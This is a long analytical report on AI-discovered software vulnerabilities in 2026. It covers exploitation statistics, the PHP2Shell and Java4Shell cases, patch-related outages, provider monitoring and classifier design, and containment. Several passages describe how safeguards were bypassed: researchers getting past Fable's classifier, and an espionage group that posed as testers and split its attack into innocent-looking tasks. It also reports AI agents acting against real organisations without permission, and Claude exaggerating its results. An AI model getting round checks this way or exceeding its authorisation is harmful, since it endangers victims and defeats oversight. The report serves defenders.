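| Google, all exploited flaws | 127 in 12 months | 141 in 8 months | +67% a month |
| Google, zero-days | 8 a month | 11 a month | about +40% |
| CISA's list, by KBY Technologies | 224 | 324 by 27 November | +45% |
| CISA's list, by Talos | | to end of September | +37% |
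| VulnCheck's list | about 450 in half a year | 495 in half a year | +10% |

The row for KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) is the most recent. The small increase VulnCheck reported is only for January to June, before GLM-5.3 and the August zero-days appeared, so it is the least informative about attackers with strong open-weight models.

Talos is right that attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries, but they still rose by between 37% and 67% in a year. Adding flaws that nobody attacks to the catalogue does not make a hospital any safer. The companies behind these counts also benefit if customers believe that only a few flaws matter, although that may well be true. The Talos article recommends Cisco's own tools, as Hinton points out, and VulnCheck sells data that help customers decide which flaws to fix first.

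### How attackers get in

Most attacks do not need a zero-day. In Verizon's 2025 report, cited by Pesoli and colleagues, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, by abusing credentials such as stolen passwords in 22%, and by phishing in 16%. In the 2025 report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, the shares were 33% for exploitation, 16% for stolen credentials and 14% for email phishing. Mandiant's shares cover only cases where investigators could identify how attackers got in, and its cases are not typical because its clients are organisations that have called in outside experts.

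Verizon's 2026 report analyses more than 22,000 breaches and lists exploitation of vulnerabilities as the most common way in, at 31%. Simulint describes these as attacks on known vulnerabilities. If so, unpatched machines are a more common problem than unknown flaws, and restricting models that find zero-days would do little directly to fix that problem.

In Google's figures, about 11 of the 18 flaws exploited in an average month were zero-days. This is consistent with Verizon's findings because Google counts flaws, while Verizon counts breaches. If a spy agency uses a zero-day against only five embassies to avoid discovery, and criminals use an old flaw against 5,000 companies, each flaw adds one to Google's total. Criminals also use zero-days. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 first came to light because attackers were already using them.

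### Whether attackers have become faster

Claims that the time to exploit has collapsed rest on widely differing figures. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, cites the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers took three days on average to exploit high-severity flaws. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of 2026 is 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. Both can be correct, because the result depends heavily on which flaws analysts include and how they calculate the average.

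Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, and the first attacks come 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 20, 60, 150, 400 and 1,200 days after disclosure. The first two flaws are zero-days because attackers were already exploiting them when they became public.

| Flaws included | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 184 days | 12.5 days |
| Without the two zero-days | 230 days | 40 days |
| Only those attacked within 90 days | 13 days | 2 days |

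Two very slow cases raise the mean of all ten. Some analysts count the days a flaw is exploited before disclosure as negative. By that method, if attackers had used the two zero-days for 100 and 300 days before anyone noticed, the mean would fall to 144 days and the median would stay the same.

The last row shows the easiest mistake to make with recent data. If all ten flaws became public three months ago, nobody has seen the three slowest attacks yet. The median is therefore two days, although attackers are no faster than before. For the same reason, grouping flaws by year of disclosure will always make attacks in the latest year look unusually fast.

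*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) presents VulnCheck's 80 days as a median, with half of exploited flaws attacked by then, while CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* calls it an average. It is much more likely to be a median. More than half of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2025 list had CVE numbers from earlier years, and if even a third of the flaws had first been attacked after a year, they alone would have raised the mean above 120 days. Joos also reports that about 200 flaws came under attack within a month, which is 40% of the 495 and fits a median of 80 days.

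Rapid7's average of three days must come from a much narrower set of cases. If attackers exploited 99 of 100 flaws immediately and the last one after 300 days, the average would already be three days. The figure is a useful warning about the flaws most attractive to attackers, but it doesn't show how long attackers take in general.

The fall from 120 to 80 days is better evidence that attackers have sped up, because the two figures are comparable, but it is a reduction of only a third. Models can now turn a fix into an exploit within hours, but attackers evidently do not do this for most flaws. Google suspects that some attackers use AI to analyse patches. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, though exploits written with AI's help may look no different from others.

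Defenders are slower than the fastest attackers. About 40% of exploited flaws come under attack within a month, while the median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to patch. Even cutting that time to five weeks would often be too late for those flaws.

### Secret attacks and averted ones

Attack statistics omit flaws that attackers use without anyone noticing. The RAND study found that secret exploits last for years on average, so some in use in 2026 may not become public until the 2030s. Google reported that detected attacks on browsers reached historical lows in 2025, which could mean that browsers had become more secure or that attackers had become better at avoiding detection.

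The statistics also leave out attacks that were prevented because somebody fixed the flaw, and preventing attacks is the main benefit that restricted release is supposed to bring. VulnCheck's figures give a rough idea of how many such attacks there could be. In the second half of 2025, about one flaw was newly exploited for every 54 new CVE entries. At that rate, the 11,000 additional entries in the first half of 2026 should have brought about 200 additional exploited flaws, but the actual increase was about 45.

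Patching may have prevented attacks using some of the missing 155 or so vulnerabilities. Others may have been of no use to attackers, so fixing them would have prevented little. Attackers may also have used some without anyone noticing, or may use them later. The total therefore can't show whether defenders prevented many attacks that year or failed to detect them.

Investigators occasionally catch an attack before it begins. CyberScoop reported that Google's researchers found a criminal group had used AI to build a zero-day exploit for a popular web-based administration tool, and that the flaw was fixed before the group could use it. This was the first compelling evidence the researchers had found of attackers using AI in this way. Their chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought the case was probably a small part of a much larger problem.

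## What happened in the PHP, Java and other cases of 2026

The harm a flaw does often depends on who learned of it first, which annual totals do not show. In the autumn of 2026, researchers found serious flaws in PHP and Java, two programming languages that much of the world's software depends on. Both cases are documented in enough detail to follow almost day by day.

### PHP in October

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find two flaws in it that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks, airlines*. In *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, Greig (2026) reports that they worked for Calif, a security start-up. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

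| October | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20, 21:57 UTC | A security firm's decoy server records another attempt |
| 21, 14:00 UTC | The PHP team releases fixes |
| 22 | The network company Cloudflare has counted millions of attempts |
| 26 | Attacks have succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers |
| 28 | News of real break-ins, through 24 firewalls, becomes public |

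Secrecy failed before the PHP2Shell fix was released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest exploitation attempt to four days before the fix, while OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports one about 16 hours before it. Either someone leaked the details or someone else found the same flaws independently. Posts collected in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) show that by 21 October people were openly discussing a leak, and some were sharing settings that might block an attack until the fix arrived. That advice may have helped people who could not wait for the fix, but it also showed everyone else which part of PHP to examine.

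The fix arrived on schedule but did not reach everyone. The PHP team released new versions of the four current branches, and corrected source code was available for three older ones. OffSeq lists the flaws as going back to version 5.4, released in 2012, but lists no fix for versions older than 7.4. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions.

Some organisations protected themselves by restricting or cutting off access. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Banks in Japan went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

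Mass exploitation does not seem to have followed. On 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempt. A day later, operators of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks, but Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, still knew of no confirmed break-in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the successful attacks on decoy servers. In December Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria, which suggests that attackers had not taken over a large share of the web.

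The attacks that succeeded were narrower and probably more serious. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. Firewalls are meant to keep attackers out, but some have control pages written in PHP, and their owners may have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix.

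Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected, which helps explain why the millions of attempts achieved so little. Many attempts were probably crude as well. OffSeq's decoys received requests from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours, and one of them sent 269 requests. The decoys recorded attempts but could not show whether they would have worked on a real server. The emergency response must also have prevented some break-ins, since an attacker cannot take over a site that is offline or already has the fix. It is unclear how much credit the response deserves, because there is no way to know what would have happened in October without it.

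### What a rumour gives away

Two months before the PHP leak, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy reported that a rumour of a flaw was enough for his AI agents to find it before the patch was public. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, because an embargo is meant to protect the details of a flaw. Rumours of a flaw used to matter less, since few people had the skill or time to look for it.

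A rumour mainly saves an attacker money. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost a little under $20,000. At that price, searching 500 programs would cost about $10 million, but an attacker who knew from a rumour which program to search would spend only $20,000. If the attacker also knew which component to search, and it made up a twentieth of the code, the search might cost $1,000. The attacker also knows there is a flaw to find, and so has reason to keep searching if the first hundred runs find nothing.

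Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that an outsider finds a flaw once a rumour about it is out. The chance that the flaw is still secret is 73% after three days, 4% after 30 days and almost zero after 90 days. The usual 90-day embargo therefore works only if hardly anyone hears of the flaw, or if it is hard to find even for someone who knows where to look. Madhavapeddy's success doesn't show how often a rumour is enough to find a flaw, since people rarely write up failed attempts. But maintainers cannot know in advance whether a rumour will be enough, so once one has started, it would be safer to treat the details as leaked and release the fix as soon as it works.

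The PHP team announced the hour of its release in advance, which let administrators have staff ready. The announcement also confirmed to attackers that PHP had a critical flaw and showed them how long they had left to exploit it. A few hours' notice probably does more good than harm, but a week's notice could give capable agents enough time to find the flaw.

### Java in November

Three days after the PHP fix, Calif reported a flaw in Java to Oracle, which maintains the language. About 90% of the 500 largest American companies use Java, including banks, airlines and telecommunications firms. The flaw, which Calif named Java4Shell, could let an attacker take over some servers without a password.

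Calif states in *Java4Shell* that its researcher Quang Luong needed one hour to find the flaw and two more to build the first working exploit, with model fees under $200. Those figures leave out Luong's expertise, the effort Calif had put into building its methods, and any searches that found nothing. It is also unclear which model Calif used. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) mentions Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while TechSpot names GPT-6 Cyber. If TechSpot is right, Calif had the restricted model before OpenAI announced its release on 5 November, and the case is an example of restricted access working as intended.

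On 9 June, 161 days before the fix for this flaw, a user posted a public report of unexplained crashes on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) identifies the flaw as the cause and adds that someone whom Oracle later credited had traced it by 8 September. No attacker is known to have noticed the report before the fix, but an AI agent could read every public crash report in a large project and check whether any of them pointed to a security flaw. Defenders would do well to run that check before attackers do.

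The flaw also shows a limit of memory safety. Java is memory-safe, but the software that runs Java programs is partly written in C, C++ and hand-coded processor instructions. The flaw was in a routine made of these processor instructions, which speeds up one common task. The faulty code reached Java 17 in January 2023. Calif argues that few programs needed the extra speed but all of them inherited the risk, and proposes using AI to find and delete code that nobody needs. Deleting code removes its flaws whether or not anyone has found them, so this is prevention in the strictest sense. However, code that looks unused is sometimes needed, and somebody has to test what is left.

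This time secrecy held, as far as anyone knows. Calif worked with government agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped to coordinate the fixes. Many people therefore knew about the flaw, but they had to keep it secret for only 24 days. Oracle released its fix at 21:00 UTC on 17 November. GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026) shows that Calif published its explanation, including an input that triggers the flaw, 13 minutes later. Calif held back the exploits it had built for particular products.

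Nobody could install an update in thirteen minutes, and some users had no update to install yet. Temurin, a free version of Java, had its fix the next day. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on theirs on 19 November. Many products contain their own copy of Java, so a company may have dozens of copies to find and replace. Publishing the explanation a few days later might have helped these users, but only a little, because attackers could have worked out the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

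Attackers had done little with the flaw by the end of November. Kovacs reports attempts but no confirmed successes by 19 November. CrowdSec's tracker shows about 100 addresses apparently trying to exploit the flaw on 24 November. That day the company refined its rule for detecting such attempts. Over the next five days, more than 16,000 of its customers' installations used the new rule and recorded one matching request in total, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe. The earlier count therefore probably included a lot of harmless traffic. CrowdSec sees only its customers' systems, but CISA had not added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 27 November either.

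The flaw is awkward to exploit on a large scale because it affects only servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and an attacker has to tailor the exploit to each application. Tailoring takes a person days, but Calif's agents built most of its later exploits almost on their own. These obstacles may therefore not protect products for long, especially those whose owners are slow to update.

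This is more worrying because in November Google discovered an AI framework built to turn security patches into exploits. Such a framework could plausibly work, since GLM-5.3 had already built exploits from public Firefox fixes for about $1,000 each. Microsoft fixed just over 1,200 flaws in November, according to The Straits Times. Trying all of them at that price would cost about $1.2 million. This estimate is rough, because Microsoft does not publish most of its source code and many of the flaws would not yield a useful exploit. Still, an attacker who once had to choose a few promising fixes could now afford to try hundreds.

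### How the two cases compare

| | PHP | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Did secrecy hold until the fix? | No | Apparently |
| First recorded attempt to exploit the flaw | 4 days before the fix | Within days after the fix |
| Was a fix ready for every affected version? | No | No, some products had to wait |
| Confirmed break-ins | 24 firewalls | None by 29 November |
| Mass exploitation | None reported | None by 29 November |

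The comparison is only weak evidence for short, well-kept embargoes. Java's outcome could also have been better because its flaw was harder to exploit. Defenders had also practised in October, and by the time of the Java disclosure many companies knew whom to call at short notice.

In both cases, somebody who wanted the flaws fixed reported them before mass exploitation could begin, which is the purpose of finding flaws first. This did not protect everyone, because targeted attackers needed only a few unpatched firewalls. The PHP case therefore supports the claim that finding a flaw first does not always prevent attacks that use it, but not the claim that defenders will keep acting too late, since they seem to have protected most websites in time.

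One leak shows that embargoes can fail, and one flaw in Java shows that programs in a memory-safe language can still be exposed to memory flaws. Estimating how often such things happen requires many cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Suppose the PHP and Java flaws were a random sample of critical flaws in widely used software. Neither led to mass exploitation, but even if 78% of such flaws did, a sample of two would include none that did about one time in 20, so two cases rule out very few possible rates.

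These cases are not a random sample. Calif chose Java after noticing that many people had not heard of PHP, and journalists covered both flaws because so many computers run the software. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 1,363 of the year's first 100,000 disclosed vulnerabilities. Most of those had no name or website and attracted very little attention.

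### The outages of mid-November

In the middle of November a string of failures hit American companies and government agencies within six days. Officials ruled out a coordinated attack, and many people suspected hurried security patches instead. The evidence for that differs a good deal from one outage to the next:

| Outage | Explanation | Traced to security patching? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email and other services, 12 November | Malfunction while rerouting user traffic | No |
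| US air traffic, 13 November | Badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre-optic line | No |
| Bank of America, 16 November | Security patching, according to its chief executive | Yes |
| JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and other banks, 16 November | Botched patches, according to a senator's office | Suspected |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Internal system outage | Unknown |
| Apple's online services, 17 November | Internal update | Unknown |
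| The NSA's internal network, 17 November | Patches for PHP | Yes |

Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, describes the air traffic failure as the longest nationwide halt to departures since the attacks of September 2001. It was the most disruptive of these events and has the clearest explanation unrelated to patching. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration attributed it to the bad installation of a new router (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). Microsoft's explanation, which TechSpot reports, doesn't involve a security fix either.

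The best-documented link is at the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Toropin and Tucker (2026) report in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the agency first attributed the failure of its classified network to "routine maintenance". The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, then said that some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched PHP. Several other sources confirmed this to CBS News (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption lasted three days.

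The evidence on the banks is mixed. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed security patching for the recent banking glitches. Moynihan is well placed to know about his own bank, but less so about its competitors. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's office also linked the banking outages to botched patches. But *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (Crosscheck, 2026) notes that JPMorgan's official explanation contradicted this account. Companies' first explanations deserve some caution, however, because "routine maintenance" at the NSA turned out to mean a security patch.

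More patches would cause more outages even if nobody became careless. Suppose one update in 1,000 breaks something important. A company that installs 60 updates a month then has a 6% chance of at least one serious failure that month, and one that installs 600 has a 45% chance. The Straits Times quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, as saying that AI lets companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities. An increase of that size could explain a cluster of unrelated failures without any change in how people test. Testing also seems to have become worse. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can use the published flaws.

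The update at the NSA may not have been hurried, however. The PHP fix had been available for 27 days when the network failed. That is longer than the four days that the first attacker recorded by Amazon had before the fix, but well within the 43 days that the median organisation in Verizon's data takes to patch. Old systems that nobody had restarted for a long time could fail after an update however carefully staff prepared it. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse.

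## What monitoring can catch

Attackers were already trying to use the PHP flaws before anyone had a fix to install, and at that point the best hope is that somebody notices. Companies that host AI models can monitor what customers ask the models to do, and organisations can monitor their own machines for signs of an intruder. If a criminal asks a hosted model to build an exploit for the flaw in the invented image library, the model's provider may see the request. If the criminal downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it at home, only the hospital with the vulnerable scanner has a chance to notice.

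### Checking who is asking

Providers can reserve risky abilities for people they have checked. OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code or investigating an intrusion. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security research. The company tested how often a model would carry out advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a login:

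| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The first two rows barely differ even though Blue removes the separate filter that screens requests, so GPT-5.6 Sol evidently refuses nearly all such requests on its own. In Red the refusals almost disappear, so protection depends on knowing who the users are and watching what they do.

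Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity and use a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Only organisations can apply for Red. They need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber and must send requests from approved network addresses. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

Anthropic also offers some defenders the results of its restricted model without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces that the model now powers Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. A customer who can only submit code for scanning has far fewer ways to misuse the model than one who can give it any instruction.

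Identity checks keep out anonymous criminals, but not someone who takes over an approved account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a threat report, describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model but failed, unlike the group that had reached Mythos Preview.

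### How Fable 5 hands off risky requests

Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic relies more on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the updated Fable 5.1 describes two stages of screening. A probe first reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and picks out those that seem to involve cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines these, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

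Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as building exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available models can also find
- benign use, such as fixing known flaws, reading logs or investigating an incident

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. They also block much of the third as a "safety margin", because Anthropic would rather stop some harmless requests than let dangerous ones through. Under this scheme, the commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face analyse its intrusion in July were blocking a benign use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders had also been running into high refusal rates.

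Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this rate does not show how often they block security work. Most people do not use Fable for that purpose. If security work made up 2% of sessions, the classifiers could block all of it and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks one bypass technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, which researchers at Amazon had used to get the model to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. The bypass reportedly led to the suspension in June. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, so the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Fable.

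Tests of unfamiliar attacks are more informative. Outside bug hunters found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing before the launch. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic reports that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 caught essentially all the harmful examples in its own coverage test and are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to jailbreak.

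Fable 5.1 is also less restrictive. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports 60% fewer false positives, though that figure doesn't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. Anthropic did not list cybersecurity among the areas with its lowest false-positive rates in September. The safeguards also affect general usefulness. Kelly reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 60.9% for the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

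Part of the improvement comes from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine instructions that users receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often do not. The rule works fairly well for a router whose manufacturer keeps the code private. It helps much less with the image library, because anyone can download its source.

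### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. If 100 of a million security requests are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will catch 99 malicious requests and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be genuine.

A second filter can greatly reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 98 of the 99 malicious requests but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so around half the remaining alarms would be genuine. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because a harmless request that triggers one filter will often trigger the other. If the second filter wrongly confirmed 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 would remain, and only about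 3% of all remaining alarms would be genuine.

The harm from false alarms depends on what follows them. If the only consequence is that the weaker Opus 4.8 answers the request, a provider can tolerate 10,000 false alarms, although the defenders affected lose the stronger model just when they need it. If a person has to spend ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes almost 1,700 hours. Providers can therefore block requests much more readily than they can ban customers or call the police.

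An account's history gives better evidence of an attack than a single request. If a filter flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 1% of everybody else's, then after 1,000 requests the attacker would have about 50 flags and an ordinary customer about ten, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Security professionals are harder to distinguish from attackers, since their work may set off the filter every day. For models of Mythos Preview's class, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

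### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case of a provider catching an attack, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

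The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. A filter that judged one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation's tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second, far faster than a person could type them.

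That sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them and notified the organisations affected. Monitoring came too late to protect the victims of the confirmed break-ins, but it may well have protected some of the other targets. A provider also has an advantage over any single victim, because it can see one group attacking many organisations.

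Some researchers urged caution about Anthropic's account because it had limited independent validation, according to AI CERTs, a company that offers AI certifications. The criticism is fair, because the report includes no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other defenders could look for in their own records. Outsiders also cannot read the conversations, so they have to trust Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude did.

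The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and the group relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. The case is decent evidence that AI can do most of the labour in an espionage operation, but it only weakly suggests that AI can run one alone.

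### What later threat reports add

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the account holders wanted help preparing for attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but their accounts scored unusually high on Anthropic's risk scale.

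The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not apply to all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone to those it missed.

The espionage group's case helps explain why detection is hard. The group received the highest possible risk score, but it used 30 recognised attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for instructions. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions.

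By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar automation among spies, criminals and a lone political activist. Its threat report for that month lists indicators of compromise for several cases. In July, Microsoft had also described one group's method of stealing data. These reports make the general pattern more credible than it was in 2025, but they do not confirm the earlier estimate of 80% to 90%.

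In the case most relevant to zero-days, a Chinese-speaking group that included two university students had Claude search around the clock for flaws in a major security product and several kinds of network equipment. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in the security product in its own laboratory.

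They did this with generally available Claude models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in any of its cases. The safeguards on these newest models may work, attackers may have found the older models good enough, or the monitoring may have missed something. A list of attackers caught, like a list of flaws found, doesn't show how many were missed.

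Stolen access makes attackers harder to spot. Software connects to a provider's model using secret codes called API keys, and anyone who steals a key can send requests in its owner's name. The political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the earlier example, an attacker's 50 flags were easy to notice next to an ordinary customer's ten. But if the attacker used a key stolen from a business that sends 100,000 requests, the business's own requests would produce about 1,000 false flags, give or take 30, and another 50 would barely stand out.

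### Noticing an intruder who used an unknown flaw

An organisation can detect an attack without knowing which flaw made it possible, because attackers rarely stop at breaking in. After taking over the hospital scanner, an intruder might look for passwords, log in to the patient database and copy records to a server abroad. Scanners don't normally do any of this, so the hospital could notice the strange connections even if nobody but the attacker knew about the flaw in the image library.

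Older detection tools mostly look for known attacks, such as files that match catalogued malware. AI makes this less reliable. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt it when they did. The group still has to reach data and take it away, so unusual behaviour is a better signal to look for.

The AI Security Institute tested this on a copy of its own cloud research platform, with the same defences as the real one. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes agents that started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. They found a previously unknown error in the platform's setup and combined five steps to get through. One model found the route for under £150.

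A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic. This did not require anyone to know about the error beforehand. But this was one test in one environment, and AISI does not report how soon the alerts came or whether anyone could have acted on them before the agents reached the data.

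According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July, two weeks before Daybreak's August expansion, during a routine test of AI agents. The team then discovered that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. Again, the team first noticed an effect of the agents' actions. The institute describes those actions as sustained, so the alarm evidently came some time after they began.

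AI can also do some of the monitoring. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports on a contest in which teams of eight students defended networks against experienced attackers. Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents, which worked with little human help and finished seventh out of 11. That result is respectable, but it doesn't yet justify entrusting a network to AI agents. The contest took place in the spring, so newer models might do better.

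### Whether anyone can respond in time

Mandiant's 2025 report gives a median of 11 days between a break-in and its discovery in the cases the company investigated in 2024. The figure leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered. It includes cases where the victim learned of the attack from a ransom note, so a shorter median would not necessarily mean that monitoring had improved.

Eleven days is far too slow for some of the attacks in Anthropic's September report. One criminal group went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. If the first alarm came after an hour and nobody read it until the next morning, the attackers could already have finished.

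Monitoring probably works better against long espionage campaigns than against criminals who copy a database and leave the same afternoon. Spies who want to read a ministry's email for months give defenders much more time to find them, and discovering them after 11 days may still prevent most of the harm.

Software can respond within seconds by disconnecting any machine that behaves strangely, but a false alarm then takes a working machine offline. If the software wrongly disconnected each machine on one day in a thousand, a hospital with 2,000 machines would lose two on an average day. The hospital might accept that for office computers, but not for a scanner with a patient inside.

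## Containment, faster repair and recovery

A hospital may not want software to disconnect a scanner with a patient inside, but it can decide in advance what an intruder could do from that scanner. Suppose a criminal has a picture file that exploits the flaw in the image library, and nobody has a fix. The criminal still has to get the file to the scanner, break out of the program that reads it, take control of the machine, move on to other machines, and then steal or destroy something. Five common defences interrupt different steps:

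| Defence | Step it interrupts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less exposed software | Reaching the flaw | The scanner accepts no files from outside the hospital |
| Sandboxing | Breaking out of the faulty program | The image reader runs in an isolated process |
| Least privilege | Gaining wider control | The image reader has no right to read passwords or change other software |
| Network segmentation | Moving to other machines | The scanner can reach the image archive but not the payroll |
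| Tested backups | Doing lasting damage | Staff can restore the patient records |

All five work even if only the attacker knows about the flaw.

### How well each defence holds

Removing exposed software is the simplest defence, and it can block an attack completely. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited let attackers take control only of servers running a certain file-sharing service. Administrators who had switched off the service because nobody used it were protected from this attack without knowing about the flaw.

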